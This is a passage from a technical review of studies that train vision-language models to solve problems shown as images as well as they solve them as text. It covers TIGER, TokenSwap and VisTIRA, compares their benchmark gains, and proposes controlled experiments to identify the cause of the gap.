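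Lau and colleagues call their method TIGER. They start with about 45,000 mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and give each one to the model both as text and as an image of that text. They keep only the problems that the model solves as text but fails as an image, then train it on those images with reinforcement learning.

The algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several replies to the same problem, scores them, and makes the better-than-average ones more probable. A reply with reward r gets the weight

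A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If two of eight replies are right and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the right ones get a weight of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. TIGER's reward depends on the answer and on whether the reply follows the required format.

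Lau and colleagues compared this with three other ways of using the same problems. Imitation trains the model to write its correct text solutions when it sees the images, which is nearly the same as self-distillation. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) trains it to prefer those solutions to its own wrong replies to the images. They also ran GRPO on the problems as text. These are the average gains for InternVL3.5-1B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B:

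| Gain on image problems (points) | Imitation | DPO | GRPO on text | GRPO on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, rendered | 6.8 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| BBH, rendered | 1.9 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| MathVista | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| MathVerse | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| MathVision | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| EMMA | −1.6 | −0.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

The last four benchmarks use ordinary diagrams and pictures, and EMMA includes chemistry, physics and coding. Neither imitation nor DPO transferred reliably to these four. For example, imitation raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on rendered MATH-500 problems by 6.2 points but lowered its EMMA score from 30.6% to 24.1%.

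GRPO on images did best on all six benchmarks. On the four with ordinary pictures, it gained 3.8 points on average, but training on text alone gained 1.8, so about half of the improvement can't come from learning to use images.

The comparison probably also underestimates the benefit of text training. Lau and colleagues chose the problems because the model could already solve them as text, so many groups of replies in the text condition would be entirely correct. Such groups give GRPO no training signal. A fairer test would train on text problems that the model fails about as often as it fails the image problems.

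Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the MathVerse geometry benchmark rose from 54.5% to 65.8%, the largest gain on any of the picture benchmarks. But a fifth of MathVerse's problems are vision-only, with the question drawn into the image, and these resemble the training images. Before training, the model scored 18.7 points lower on them than on the same problems with the question typed. Closing that gap alone would have raised the overall score by 3.7 points. Some of the other 7.6 points probably came from the model getting better at working with diagrams, or just at geometry.

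The gains are small on images still less like the training data. They average 1.0 point on ChartQAPro's charts and about 1.5 on RoboSpatial-Home, which tests spatial relations in indoor scenes. All four models improved on both, so chance is an unlikely explanation. These gains are measured against the untrained models, though, so some of them might also have come from training on text.

Even on rendered text, TIGER does more than restore access to existing abilities. In one run after training, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 414 of the 500 MATH-500 problems as images. Before training, it solved about 378 of them when given them as text, so training let it solve at least 36 problems that it could not previously solve in either form. Lau and colleagues compare the new image scores with the old text scores, but the size of the remaining gap depends on how well the trained model does on text.

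They also tested whether selecting the problems matters. With InternVL3.5-1B, training on the selected problems gave an average score 3.1 points higher than training on random problems from the same collection. They attribute this to targeting the gap. But a random sample also contains problems that the model always solves or never solves, which are useless to GRPO. A comparison with random problems that have a similar failure rate on images would show whether it matters that the model could solve the selected problems as text.

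### Pictures in sentences, puzzles and homework

Hua and colleagues tested their TokenSwap method with a cleaner control. They took 116,722 requests from a collection of chat data and replaced some words with pictures, leaving the answers unchanged. They then trained one copy of Qwen2-VL-7B on this version and another on the original text, each mixed with the same general data about images. The vision encoder stayed frozen. The gap on their benchmark was 16.7 points for the copy trained with the pictures, 26.8 for the copy trained on the original text, and 23.2 for a baseline trained only on the general data.

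They repeated this with InternVL3-8B and a smaller sample:

| TokenSwap accuracy (%) | Text | With pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 74.1 | 43.8 | 30.3 |
| With extra text | 75.3 | 42.9 | 32.4 |
| With extra pictures | 74.8 | 51.8 | 23.0 |

Both copies learned from the same answers, so longer replies or a better format can't explain the difference. The pictures must have taught the model something, perhaps to recognise more objects, to connect them with the surrounding words, or just to handle pictures in the middle of a sentence. Training with pictures inserted next to the words, instead of in place of them, would give the model practice with pictures mid-sentence without requiring it to recognise anything.

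The gains carry over to some tasks but not others. Training on pictures of objects raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy at reading photographed words from 90.03% to 91.96%, most of the way to the 92.70% it reached after training on photographed words. Training on photographed words did not help with the object pictures, where accuracy fell from 44.66% to 43.93%. On GQA, a set of ordinary questions about photographs, models trained with each of the four TokenSwap variants scored within 0.3 points of the baseline.

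Xu and colleagues also raised image scores substantially by training on CrossMath's number puzzles. Their published code can test an adapted model on restyled versions of the puzzles. Improvement on all of these versions would show that the model hadn't just become used to the original screenshots. But every version is still a grid of numbers, so it wouldn't show that the training helps with maps or molecules.

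VisTIRA, from Khaki and colleagues, lets the model calculate with a program. The model writes a short explanation and some Python code, then stops while other software runs the code. Once it has the result, it either continues in the same way or answers. To teach Qwen2.5-VL-7B this routine, the researchers had GPT-4o solve photographed homework problems from a collection called SnapAsk. The photographs came without correct answers, so the researchers kept the 147,948 for which GPT-4o's program and its ordinary written solution agreed.

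| Accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | Rendered problems | Homework photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.77 | 32.53 |
| Trained on written solutions | 58.10 | 34.18 |
| Trained on solutions with code | 60.97 | 37.96 |

Training on written solutions to the same photographs helped much less, so familiarity with homework explains only part of the gain. The model also improved on the rendered problems, which it had not trained on, but by only 2.2 points. GPT-4o's answers probably also served as the answer key for the test photographs. If so, part of the larger gain on the photographs could come from learning to make GPT-4o's mistakes.

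The untrained model scores 64.19% when it gets the rendered problems as text, 5.4 points higher than when it gets them as images. VisTIRA raises the image score by 2.2 points. We can't tell whether this narrowed the gap, because a program that does the arithmetic should help with typed problems too, and there is no text score for the trained model. Giving the untrained model a transcription along with the image raised its score to 63.89%, which nearly closed the gap with no training.

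### Does a successful remedy identify the cause?

A higher score after training on images doesn't by itself show what caused the gap. The training can raise the score by making replies longer, fixing their format, improving the model's mathematics or making the images more familiar, and the gap may not have come from a weakness in any of these.

Better general reasoning can raise image scores without any practice on images. *X-Reasoner* (2025) used only text to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason, and the model improved on tasks with images. It kept its advantage after the researchers removed the questions that a model could answer without the image.

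Such gains also don't extend to every kind of picture. Yuan and colleagues tested five models that other teams had built by giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B additional reasoning training. On average, these gained 3.1 points on MathVista, 3.9 on MathVerse and 3.4 on MathVision, but made no comparable gains on word problems drawn as cartoon scenes. TIGER's gains for the same base model on those three benchmarks are 1.7, 3.6 and 3.0 points. The two teams ran their own tests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show that gains of this size don't require training aimed at the gap.

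To separate the possible causes, an experimenter could train four copies of one model on the same problems:

| Problem shown as | Model learns to write | What the training can improve |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Worked solution | Mathematics, length and format |
| Image | Transcription | Reading and familiarity with the images |
| Image | Final answer only | Familiarity and format, but not length |
| Image | Worked solution | All of these, and access |

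All four copies, and the untrained model with a clear instruction to reason step by step, would then attempt new problems in both image and text form. They should have the same token limit, and the scoring should accept any clearly stated answer. If the first copy did as well on images as the fourth, the cause would be length, format or weak mathematics. If the second did as well as the fourth, the cause would be difficulty reading the images or unfamiliarity with them. If the access account is right, only the fourth copy would close the gap.

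That result could still mean that the fourth copy learned to read images more carefully while solving problems, which copying out a problem doesn't practise. To check this, the experimenter could change one number in each test image and see whether each model's working starts from the new number. If the untrained model often got the number wrong and the trained copy rarely did, the training would have improved the copy's reading.
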